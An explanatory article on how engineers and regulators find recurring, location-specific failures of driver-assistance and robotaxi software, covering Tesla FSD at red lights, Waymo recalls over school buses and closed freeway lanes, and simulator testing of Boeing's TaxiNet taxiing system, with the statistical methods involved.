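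By December 3, 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), it asked Tesla for much of what an outsider would need to find more places like Joppa. It requested the latitude and longitude, software version, and map version for each incident. For crashes, it also requested a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, including what the car detected and whether that conflicted with the map. The answers could show whether a car failed to detect the light or detected it and ran it anyway.

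NHTSA also asked Tesla for the monthly miles its cars had driven with FSD on and a description of every relevant software change. For each change, Tesla had to say whether it planned to file a recall and, if not, explain its technical or legal reasons. The request therefore covers whatever Tesla did about the Joppa intersection.

The answers were due on January 19, 2026, but Tesla asked for more time. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), Tesla was searching its records for words that might describe a traffic violation. The search returned many unrelated items. Staff were reading about 300 records a day and had 8,313 left. In February, NHTSA gave Tesla until March 9 to supply vehicle logs, crash-recorder data and video. In March, it moved the deadline for Tesla's own analyses and software changes to April 13, and it then gave Tesla until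 April 17 to submit the last crash narratives.

Tesla may be able to search driving data by location, even though it used a keyword search here. NHTSA had asked for complaints, field reports, lawsuits and similar records, which are mostly text. But a keyword search finds only incidents that somebody described in writing, and many drivers who brake in time never write to anyone.

In September 2026, PE25012 was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, and had not led to a recall, according to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026). No reports of an upgrade or closure had appeared by early December. Electrek reported that NHTSA moved a separate investigation, into how FSD performs in sun glare, fog and dust, to the next stage in March 2026.

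### Turning fleet records into a list of places

A company with a large fleet does not have to wait for complaints if its cars record every intervention, hard braking and unexpected stop.

The records need sorting by cause first, because people take over for many reasons. *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) reports 26 drives of a Volkswagen van with open-source driving software on a 9.9-kilometre route with 13 traffic lights. Safety drivers or remote operators took control 30 times. An expert reviewed the recordings and attributed 12 takeovers to perception, 8 to planning, 3 to hardware and 1 to the van's estimate of its own position. In the other 6, the van had done nothing wrong and the safety driver was overcautious.

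The next step is to match each event to a stretch of road and a direction of travel. Satellite positioning can be several metres off, and cars approaching an intersection from the north face different lights from those approaching from the south. If an analyst combines all four approaches, a failure rate of 2% on one of them may look like 0.5%.

The analyst then has to count how often cars passed each place with the system on. Seegert and colleagues got this count with almost no extra work because they repeated one route, but they made only 26 passes. If the van failed on 2% of passes at some place, there would be a 59% chance of seeing no failure there in 26 passes.

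#### Density clustering

*Spatial Aggregation of Autonomous Vehicle Feedback* (2023), a patent application, describes using the DBSCAN algorithm to group takeovers of self-driving cars. The analyst chooses a distance, ε, and a minimum number of events. An event is a "core point" if at least that many events, including itself, lie within ε of it. Every event within ε of a core point joins its cluster, and if that event is also a core point, the events within ε of it join too. The algorithm treats events outside every cluster as noise.

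If ε is 30 metres and the minimum is four events, four takeovers beside one stop line form a cluster, while a single takeover two streets away is noise. Distance can include time as well as position, so that old and recent events at the same corner count as far apart. It can also include the meaning of the operator's notes, so that "bike" and "bicycle" count as nearly the same. The application suggests removing "no-fault" takeovers as well, such as those when the operator wanted a break.

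DBSCAN finds places with many events, which are often places with many cars. An intersection with 10,000 passes and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 produces about 10 failures, while one with 200 passes and a rate of 1 in 50 produces about 4. DBSCAN would find the first more easily, even though the second has 20 times the failure rate. On a congested road, it can also link one event to the next until a single cluster runs for miles.

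#### Scan statistics

Scan statistics, which epidemiologists use to look for local outbreaks of disease, take traffic into account. The analyst moves a window over the map and compares the number of events inside it, *c*, with the number expected from the passes there, *E*. If the whole fleet has *C* events, a common score for windows with more events than expected is:

Score = *c* ln(*c*/*E*) + (*C* − *c*) ln((*C* − *c*)/(*C* − *E*))

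If a fleet has 1,000 interventions in 10 million passes, its rate is 1 in 10,000. At that rate, an intersection with 200 passes should have 0.02 interventions. If it has four, its score is about 17.

Among thousands of windows, some will score highly by luck. To allow for this, the analyst distributes the 1,000 interventions at random, in proportion to the passes at each place, and records the highest score anywhere on the map. The analyst does this 999 times, then compares the real scores with these random maximums. If a real score is higher than all of them, chance is a poor explanation for it.

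#### From a place to a cause

A statistical hot spot still doesn't show what triggers the failures. Engineers can look for the trigger by grouping events by scene as well as by place, for example by putting together those from all intersections where two sets of lights stand close to each other. Researchers similarly group a medical AI's errors by features the images share.

Engineers can also replay the recorded camera images through the software to see whether the mistake recurs. But a recording contains only the view from the path the car took, so once the software chooses a different path, the engineers need a simulator or another drive. If the car fails on 2% of passes, ten test passes have only an 18% chance of reproducing the failure.

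Companies disclose little of this work. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, assumed that makers analysed failures in their own test fleets but found no public information about it. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of safety evidence for FSD (Supervised), reports more than 230,000 tests at particular traffic lights, roundabouts, crosswalks and other road features in six European cities, with a pass rate of over 99% and no safety-critical events. So Tesla tests by location, at least on fixed routes. But a pass rate of just over 99% would allow more than 2,000 failed tests, and the summary figure does not show whether failures were spread over all six cities or concentrated at a few locations.

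### How smoothing can hide a dangerous intersection

Raw failure rates are unreliable at sites with little traffic. An intersection with one intervention in two passes has a raw rate of 50%, but two passes are too few to conclude that it is unusually dangerous. Statisticians therefore often move each site's estimate toward the average, a method called shrinkage or smoothing.

One common method starts with a gamma distribution, which describes how likely different failure rates are before the analyst looks at the site's own data. Its two parameters, *a* and *b*, act like *a* imaginary interventions in *b* imaginary passes. After *k* real interventions in *n* real passes, the estimate is:

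Estimated rate = (*a* + *k*)/(*b* + *n*)

With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 5,000, the average site has an intervention once in 10,000 passes. Our intersection, with four interventions in 200 passes, has a raw rate of 0.02. Its smoothed rate is 4.5/5,200, or about 0.0009, which is less than a twentieth of the raw rate.

Smoothing can also change which site an engineer visits first. A busier intersection with 10 interventions in 5,000 passes has a raw rate of 0.002, a tenth of the quieter intersection's. But its smoothed rate, 10.5/10,000 or about 0.001, is higher than the quieter intersection's, so it moves ahead.

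The arithmetic is correct, but the starting assumption is wrong for this kind of search. This gamma distribution assumes that failure rates vary around a single average and makes a rate of 2% practically impossible, so four interventions in 200 passes look like extraordinarily bad luck at a fairly ordinary intersection. If a few sites have a specific fault that the others lack, the analyst needs a model that allows for such sites.

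A mixture model does this. Assume that 1 site in 100,000 is faulty and fails on 2% of passes, while all the others fail on 1 pass in 10,000. Before looking at the data, the odds that our intersection is faulty are about 1 to 100,000. Four interventions and 196 clean passes multiply those odds by:

(0.02/0.0001)⁴ × (0.98/0.9999)¹⁹⁶ ≈ 31 million

With the same data as before, the odds are now about 300 to 1 that the site is faulty, and the best estimate of its failure rate is close to 2%. Ordinary smoothing would have hidden the site the analyst was looking for.

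Each extra intervention multiplies the odds of a fault by about 200. With three interventions in 200 passes, the odds would be only about 1.5 to 1 in favour of a fault, and with two they would be about 130 to 1 against. The odds also depend on the guess about how rare faulty sites are. If only 1 site in 10 million is faulty, four interventions give odds of about 3 to 1 in favour. That would still justify sending someone to look at the intersection, since a visit takes little effort compared with the harm a crash could do.

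This model is too simple for real use because it allows only two failure rates. It would classify the busier intersection, with 10 interventions in 5,000 passes, as ordinary, even though an ordinary site would average about 0.5 in that many passes. A practical model would let faulty sites have a wide range of rates.

Both calculations also assume that each pass is independent. Four interventions by four different drivers are strong evidence, but one nervous commuter could intervene four times, so an analyst should count separate drivers as well as separate events.

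### What the records miss

Drivers learn where FSD fails and can switch it off there. Suppose ten commuters each pass a bad intersection 500 times a year, and FSD fails on 2% of those passes. If they all kept using it, it would fail about 100 times a year. If each of them switched it off there after the first failure, it would fail only about 10 times, in about 500 passes with FSD on.

The failure rate is still 2% if the analyst divides by those 500 passes, but dividing by all 5,000 gives 0.2% and makes the intersection look ten times safer than it is. A company could use this habit as a warning sign by looking for intersections where drivers regularly switch the system off shortly before and on again after. Drivers may have other reasons for doing so, but places where many drivers do this are worth investigating.

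Repeated failures are harder to find on rarely used roads. At an intersection with five FSD passes a year and a 2% failure rate, the average wait for the first failure is ten years. No statistical method can identify such an intersection from its records alone. Grouping intersections by scene helps, because 1,000 similar ones with the same number of FSD passes and the same failure rate would produce about 100 failures a year. This works only if the analyst has correctly guessed which scene features matter.

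Some failures are also hard to spot in a car's own log. If the car mistakes a red light for green and nobody intervenes, the log shows an ordinary drive through a green light. To detect the mistake, the company would need another source, such as the timing of the signals or a second car that recorded the same light as red a moment earlier.

Outsiders usually can't map these failures because public records often omit their locations. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements, meaning switches from automated to human control. Banerjee and colleagues examined 5,328 of them, covering 1,116,605 miles of automated driving by 144 cars from September 2014 to November 2016. Accident reports gave the location, but companies did not have to include it in disengagement reports. Each company also used its own format. One Waymo entry they reproduce gives only the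 month, the type of road and a short phrase about a reckless road user.

Banerjee and colleagues used language-processing software to sort the descriptions in these reports and attributed 64% of disengagements to the machine-learning system. But a reader could not tell from the descriptions whether a hundred disengagements on city streets happened at a hundred intersections or at one. Seegert and colleagues note that critics also object to inconsistent reporting and an ambiguous definition of a disengagement, which make companies hard to compare.

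Federal complaints have a similar gap. The Florida owner named the intersection where the Model Y ran the light, but the name is blacked out in the public version. CarComplaintData's *2026 TESLA MODEL Y Forward Collision Avoidance Problems* includes a December 2025 complaint about a car that stopped at a red light, then drove through it and a second one about 100 feet further on. The owner does not say whether FSD was on. Two lights so close together could well lead a car to follow the wrong one. The road names are also removed from this complaint.

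Journalists have tried to fill in some of the missing details. In *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, Electrek matched a fatal crash in New Jersey to Tesla's redacted federal data, which showed that a driver-assistance system had been on. Hill and Parkinson (2026) report more matches in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. The matching is slow and depends on somebody having reported the crash publicly.

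### The Cruise cars on Gough Street

When robotaxis from Cruise, a General Motors company, stalled, they blocked the street, so anyone could see the failure. One summer, up to 20 of them stopped at Fulton and Gough in San Francisco and held up traffic for about two hours. Some months later, six more stopped for about 20 minutes at Hayes and Gough, two blocks away. The Autopian's *Why Do Autonomous Cars Keep Shutting Down* argues that Cruise's service area was too large for two stalls so close together to be chance.

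The two events are weaker evidence than 26 separate stalls would be, because one car blocking a street may trap those behind it, and a lost data connection could stop a whole group at once. After the second event, Cruise said that one car had had a technical problem. The Autopian pointed out that this did not explain why the other five were stuck. In the coincidence formula, the events count as two incidents, which make one possible pair. If Cruise's traffic had been spread evenly over 100 neighbourhoods, the chance of both happening in the same one would have been 1 in 100. It would have been higher if many trips started, ended or passed near Gough Street.

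People also noticed the shared street only after the second event. They would probably have been just as struck by two stalls outside the same hotel or on the same bus route, and with so many possible patterns, at least one is fairly likely to appear by chance.

Cruise could have checked its own records for how many of its cars passed through the area each night, how often a single car stopped there for reasons other than a traffic jam, and whether the first car to stop each time had met the same condition. If the first cars had stopped for unrelated reasons, it was probably a coincidence that they stopped on the same street. If both had lost their connection or misread the same part of the map, Cruise could have started by investigating that shared problem. The Autopian asked the company for more detail, but Cruise had given no specific explanation at the time of the article.

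## Robotaxis, a towed truck, school buses and closed freeway lanes

Outsiders could only guess what Cruise's stalls near Gough Street had in common. Waymo's failures are easier to study, because a company that recalls a vehicle in the United States has to tell NHTSA what went wrong and what it is doing about it. Waymo owns all its cars, so its recalls are mostly public notices of software updates that may already be finished. Its filings since 2024 describe three failures that recurred under the same conditions.

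### Two collisions with one pickup

In the Phoenix collisions of December 2023, the tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at a constant angle, so the pickup stretched across a centre turn lane and a traffic lane. Waymo said this "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks caused both collisions by leading its software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly.

A driving system must predict where nearby vehicles will be over the next few seconds, and the direction a vehicle points is usually a good clue. This pickup was moving away from where it pointed. Waymo has not published the faulty prediction, but software that relied on the pickup's heading could have predicted that it would leave space it continued to occupy.

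After the first collision, the tow truck kept driving with the pickup still in the same position, so a second Waymo car met the same scene. Engineers rarely see such an odd scene twice. As with the second Tesla in Mountain View, a broken part in one car can't explain both failures, but the two Waymo cars shared the same software.

The second collision also suggests how likely the software was to fail in this situation. If each Waymo car that met the truck had a probability *p* of hitting it, the probability that two cars would both hit it was *p*². That is below 5% for any *p* under 22%, so *p* was probably above 22%. But this assumes that only two Waymo cars met the truck, and Waymo has not said whether others passed it safely. If ten had met it and two had hit it, the same method would put the lower limit near 4%, which is still very high for a collision.

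Waymo learned of the problem from the collisions. Neither car was carrying passengers, and the damage was minor. Waymo told the Phoenix police the same day and NHTSA four days later, then updated the fleet between December 20 and January 12. The recall, Waymo's first, came in February 2024 and covered about 444 vehicles, according to Fronteras Desk's *Waymo issues recall after 2 vehicles collide with same tow truck*. By then, no car in the fleet was running the faulty software.

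### An update that made cars drive past school buses

When a school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm. Texas law then requires drivers to stop and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped for a bus, then drove on while the arm was still out.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced this behaviour to a software release dated August 20, which it deployed broadly in mid-September. Waymo's cars already had a rule to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", including public and school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, so a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The older rule then made the car drive on to get out of the way.

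The rule had not caused this harm before the release, and the new predictions may well have been better on average. An engineer who tested either part separately could have missed the problem. To find it, somebody had to run the whole system in front of a stopped school bus and wait long enough for the car to move.

The first event that Waymo later linked to the defect happened on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. Nobody issued a traffic ticket, but Waymo caught the event while reviewing how its cars behave on public roads. In October, its engineers investigated why cars were passing school buses more often and found the cause.

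A rise like this can mislead an analyst who counts events per mile. Schools had reopened in August, so Waymo's cars would have met more school buses in September than in July whatever software they ran. Counting events per stopped bus is better. Comparing cars on the old and new software in the same week is better still, and a gradual rollout makes that possible. Suppose each group meets 1,000 stopped buses, and monitoring finds one early departure with the old release and seven with the new one. If the two releases were equally good, each of the eight events would be equally likely to come from either group, and the chance of seven or more coming from the new release would be 9/256, or about 3.5%. An engineer would have good reason to halt the rollout, even though 993 of the new release's 1,000 encounters had gone well.

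People outside Waymo noticed the problem independently. On the same day as the first event in Waymo's chronology, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and along the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 based on one media report of the incident. The opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025), says Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. Partly for that reason, the agency thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

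Waymo cars had also illegally passed school buses in Austin, Texas. The school district's bus drivers had not reported any violations, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. After the news from Atlanta, the district's police reviewed video from cameras mounted on the buses to catch drivers who ignore the stop arm, and they found repeated violations by Waymo cars. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, points out that most of the reports come from Austin because its buses have these cameras. The reports from Atlanta depended on somebody happening to see a violation, so the locations of known incidents partly reflect where buses have cameras. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman suggests that other districts consider installing cameras before robotaxis arrive.

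### Violations after the fix

On October 30, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to issue a hotfix rather than wait for the next regular release, and the company installed it on all affected cars between November 5 and 17. The hotfix stopped the software from prioritizing getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo decided on a recall on December 2, after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses, and filed it on December 10 for 3,067 vehicles. It linked no collisions and 12 citations to the defect, with all the citations from between September 25 and November 14.

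Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a November 20 letter from the school district's lawyers, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo said in a November 5 letter that software updates were in place. One car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

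Those five violations are weak evidence against the hotfix because Waymo didn't finish installing it until November 17, so some of the cars may have been running the old software. Later violations are stronger evidence. On December 1, a Waymo passed a bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to the district's police chief, quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that federal investigators are also examining an incident on March 25, 2026.

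At least one of the later violations had a different cause. On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo on East Oltorf Street in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children on the other side of the road. The car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises Waymo's cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary account. The November hotfix could not have prevented this violation, because it dealt with cars moving to clear the way, not with their questions to remote assistants.

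Some earlier violations may also have had other causes. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, and the August release can't have caused any that happened before August 20. Koopman asked early on whether the behaviour was old or new, because either answer would be uncomfortable for Waymo. If it was old, the company had missed it or left it unfixed. If it was new, the millions of safe miles Waymo had driven before the release were a poor guide to how its cars would behave around school buses afterwards.

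On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the remedy was adequate and why incidents had continued. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after the date Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received "no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

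Most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if the weekly rate fell, because the period before it was short. The August release had been in wide use for about nine weeks when Waymo finished installing the hotfix. Almost a year then passed before NHTSA opened the query, perhaps 35 weeks of it in term time. If there were 12 incidents before the fix and 13 after it, the weekly rate would have fallen by more than 70%. With 50 afterwards, it would not have fallen at all. A fair comparison would also account for the size of the fleet and the number of buses it met.

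Those missing numbers also make it hard to compare Waymo with human drivers. Koopman's rough calculation suggests that Waymo's cars broke school bus laws perhaps ten times as often as people do. He says Waymo maintains that its cars were better than people from the start. On East Oltorf Street, five other vehicles passed the same bus, which suggests that human drivers are a low standard here, though one morning on one street is too little evidence to settle the comparison.

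### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway failures began in Phoenix on April 11, 2026, when a Waymo drove past signs closing a ramp and entered a planned construction zone. The same thing happened five more times on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had better ways to learn of planned closures and respond to them. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones separating an open lane from a closed one and continued through an active construction zone. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a couple whose taxi sped through a San Francisco construction zone that month while police chased it.

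Waymo gave two causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In some cases the software did not recognise the construction zone, and in others it gave too much weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. A coned-off lane is often the emptiest part of the road, so software that treats a slow truck or an object ahead as more important than the cones may steer between them. The school bus failure was similar, since a sensible rule about not blocking other vehicles overrode a more important one about children.

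Waymo took its cars off freeways again on May 19, decided on a recall on June 8 and filed it on June 17. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and the fix was still in development, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. By July 2, Waymo had described the finished fix, new software that recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight against other hazards and slowed the car whenever it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. Updates began on June 16, freeway driving began to resume on June 25, and every car had the new software by June 29.

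Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6. On November 6, the company changed its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", as Wilkins quotes the filing. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the following day another Waymo tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

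California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. On November 19, it filed a second freeway recall, 26E086, for 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the remedy was still in development and that nobody had been hurt in the closed-lane incidents.

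The June remedy did not end the problem, but it may have reduced it. Waymo reported 13 entries in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, some of which fell under its own restrictions, and eight in the 37 days from October 1 to November 6. To tell whether the cars had improved at handling closures, we would need to know how many they handled correctly in each period. The June recall also covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the second recall includes the sixth, so some of the autumn incidents may have involved cars outside the June recall.

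### One closure or several?

The recall filings do not establish that several cars made the same mistake at the same closure, although five entries in one day and seven in another suggest it. Waymo referred to "construction zones" in Phoenix, in the plural, for the six April events together, and to freeway lanes in the Bay Area without naming a road. April 11 was a Saturday and April 19 a Sunday, and road agencies often schedule work for weekends, so the cars could have met several closures in one day.

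The evidence suggests, but does not establish, that the November 9 incidents happened at one site. California's motor vehicle department placed three cars near the small city of Burlingame, and Rivers writes of a single active construction zone. But The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the cars entered construction zones "on separate occasions". The three cars could have driven into the same closure at different times of night, which would fit both accounts.

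As at Joppa, the answer affects how broad the repair has to be. If seven failures happened at one closure, the cause could be something unusual about that site, such as wide gaps between the cones. Failures at seven different closures would suggest a broader weakness.

The answer also affects how much a quick warning could achieve. Suppose Waymo had a system that closed a stretch of freeway to the whole fleet as soon as one car drove into a coned-off lane. Its cars drove into such lanes 16 times on April 11, April 19, May 18 and November 9. If each day's entries happened at one closure, with enough time between them for the warning to arrive, the system would have allowed four entries and prevented 12. If every entry happened at a different closure, it would have prevented none. A company can check this in minutes from its location records, and regulators could ask for the coordinates, as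 NHTSA did in the Tesla investigation.

### Counting clean encounters

Both the school bus update and the June freeway update looked finished when Waymo installed them. To know whether a fix works, engineers need to count how often the updated cars encounter the trigger and get through it without failing.

Suppose the repaired software still fails with probability *p* each time it meets the trigger. The chance of *n* clean encounters in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Engineers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The limit is where:

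(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. The road checks at Joppa rely on this rule of thumb. Waymo would need about 3,000 clean encounters with stopped school buses to show that a car drives past fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them. Three thousand clean miles would be almost no evidence, since a car can easily drive that far during the summer holidays without meeting a stopped school bus.

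How long this takes depends on how common the trigger is. If the fleet covers two million miles a week and meets a stopped school bus once in 10,000 miles, it has 200 encounters a week and needs 15 weeks to reach 3,000. A pickup towed backwards at an angle is far rarer. By February 2024, Waymo's cars had driven a little over 10 million miles and hit such a pickup twice. If they met one every 5 million miles, a fleet driving two million miles a week would need about 144 years to meet 3,000. Testing a trigger that rare requires a track or a simulator.

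Showing that a fix helps takes less evidence. If the old software failed once in 20 encounters, 60 encounters without a failure are enough to show that the new software is better, but they don't justify a company's announcement that the problem is solved. If the test allows one failure, engineers need about 4,700 encounters rather than 3,000 to support the same limit of 1 in 1,000.

The same reasoning applies to the freeway failures, with days in place of encounters. Eight incidents in 37 days is one every four or five days. At that rate, Waymo would have needed a clean run of about 14 days to be 95% confident that the November 6 change had reduced the rate at all, but the clean run lasted three days. If the eight incidents happened in pairs on four nights, making only four independent occasions, Waymo would have needed about four weeks.

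The calculation depends on what engineers count as an encounter. Three thousand passes by the same bus on the same street are closer to one test than to 3,000. Encounters also vary in layout. In Atlanta, the car came from a side street, and in Austin it faced the bus across a five-lane road. If 1% of encounters involve a side street, then 3,000 clean encounters include about 30 of that kind, which is not enough to rule out a 10% failure rate for them. A company that wants to vouch for each variant has to count its encounters separately.

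Failures also have to be noticed to be counted. Waymo's reply to NHTSA was about citations, which depend on cameras, witnesses and police. If these catch one early departure in four, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* encounters without a citation is 12/*n* rather than 3/*n*. Waymo's own recordings would be better evidence, although its logs could omit a bus that the software failed to recognise, just as a Tesla's log could omit a red light that the software classified as green.

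Finally, the count applies to only one version of the software. Waymo updates its cars regularly, and the August 2025 release broke behaviour that had apparently worked before. Strictly speaking, the count should restart with every release, but then no company could ever finish. Engineers can instead replay recorded encounters through each new release and retest, in a simulator or on the road, only those in which the car would act differently. This preserves much of the old evidence.

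### Restrictions, maps and remote help

A software fix lowers the conditional failure probability, while a restriction lowers only exposure. Restrictions are usually much faster, as Waymo's own dates show.

| Event | Remedy | Time after the event |
|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup, December 11, 2023 | New software | Started after 9 days, finished after 32 |
| First school bus event, September 22, 2025 | New software | Started after 44 days, finished after 56 |
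| Flooded road, April 20, 2026 | Limits based on weather and maps | Same day |
| Bay Area closed lanes, May 18, 2026 | No freeway driving | 1 day |
| Bay Area closed lanes, May 18, 2026 | New software | Started after 29 days, finished after 42 |

An empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. That day, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. These restrictions were the entire interim remedy in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covered 3,791 vehicles. They did not change how the software responded to deep water, and Waymo was still working on a permanent fix.

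Such limits work only where the company can tell in advance where the trigger will be. It can map forecast storms and announced road closures, but not a rolling roadblock before the police begin it, or cones that a work crew puts out early or in the wrong lane. This is probably why Waymo stopped using freeways altogether. Doing so avoids every closed freeway lane, announced or not, but passengers lose their fastest routes and the cars spend more time on ordinary streets, which have their own dangers.

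School buses fall in between, because their hours are predictable even if their exact positions are not. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it would comply. Waymo declined, and the district's police chief told reporters that the company disagreed with the district about the risk, according to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025).

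Waymo had reasons to refuse. The ban would have taken its cars off the road for more than eight hours of each school day, and people who needed a ride would have travelled with human drivers, who also pass school buses. Waymo had also finished installing its hotfix three days before the letter. But by then the new software had had very few encounters with school buses without a violation, and the violation on December 1 came less than two weeks later. Koopman mentions less disruptive options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking software to avoid the buses. Waymo could have used either while it was still finding out whether the hotfix worked.

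With remote help, the car stays in service and asks a person about difficult moments. The advantage over a software fix is that a person does not share the network's weaknesses, but people make mistakes of their own, as the assistant in Michigan did. If cars ask about every stopped school bus and always follow the answer, the assistants have to be right 999 times in 1,000 to keep the failure rate at 1 in 1,000. Asking two assistants would help less than it seems to, because both would see the same video, and an image that misled one could easily mislead the other. It would be safer to let an assistant tell a car to keep waiting but require stronger evidence before the car may go, because going too early can kill someone, while waiting too long usually means a delay of a minute.

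Remote help also works better for a stopped car than a moving one. At 65 mph, a car travels about 95 feet per second, so if an assistant needs ten seconds to understand the scene, the car will be about 950 feet into a construction zone by then. Remote assistants will therefore seldom keep a car from entering a closed freeway lane, though they can help it get out.

While Waymo's cars are kept off freeways, they can't show that they have learned to handle closed lanes there, and every restriction has this drawback. Waymo therefore has to collect its clean encounters elsewhere before it returns. On a test track where staff could set up 50 different closures a day, 3,000 encounters would take 60 days. A simulator could run as many overnight, but the result would only be as good as its imitation of cones, work lights and traffic.

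## Searching a flight simulator for the conditions that defeat an aircraft AI

Engineers can also use a simulator to find triggers before any vehicle encounters them. In a method called *falsification*, they write down a requirement, then search for conditions in which the system breaks it. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues applied this method to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway, in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

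A camera on the right wing photographs the runway ahead. A neural network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the runway. A handwritten program turns these estimates into a steering angle. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

Boeing gave the network to researchers at Berkeley without describing its training images, so they didn't know what gaps those images might have. After the first round of tests, Boeing explained the training, and the Berkeley team trained its own copy and repeated the experiments. The published figures come from that copy, which behaved much like the original.

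### Four thousand runs

The team used the VerifAI toolkit to choose test conditions and record the results, and the X-Plane flight simulator to render the camera images and simulate the aircraft's motion.

| Condition | Range searched |
|---|---|
| Time of day | 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. |
| Clouds | Six types, from clear to stormy |
| Rain | None in two-thirds of runs, otherwise 25% to 100% on the simulator's scale |
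| Starting distance along the runway | 0 to 2,000 metres |
| Starting distance from the centreline | Up to 8 metres left or right |
| Starting heading | Up to 30 degrees off |

In each run, VerifAI picked the conditions at random and TaxiNet steered for 30 seconds. Many runs began more than 1.5 metres from the centreline, so the team changed the requirement to coming within 1.5 metres in the first 10 seconds and staying there. The aircraft did so in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs, and in 9.1% it left the runway.

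These figures don't predict how often TaxiNet would fail in service, because real aircraft would seldom start 8 metres off the centreline and pointing 30 degrees away from it. The runs are still useful because VerifAI stored the conditions of each one, which let the team look for what the failures had in common.

### Tracing the failures to their causes

The researchers plotted the results against each condition in turn. TaxiNet worked well in the late morning but consistently failed in the early morning, which they attributed to dim light. They did not test this explanation separately, but later measurements support it. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) reports that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images and only 53.87% of dark ones.

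Performance was similar along the whole runway except for starts between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres, where the aircraft veered off completely. The airport map showed that another runway crosses this one at about 1,450 metres, and in the simulated images the centreline and edge markings both disappeared there. Only about 7.5% of random starts fall in that stretch, but an aircraft that taxis the full length of the runway crosses it every time.

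The third pattern was harder to explain. TaxiNet did badly between 2 and 3 p.m. under a clear sky, even though the runway was bright and easy to see. It did very well at noon, when the light was brightest. The researchers compared images from different times and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. Clouds made the shadow much fainter.

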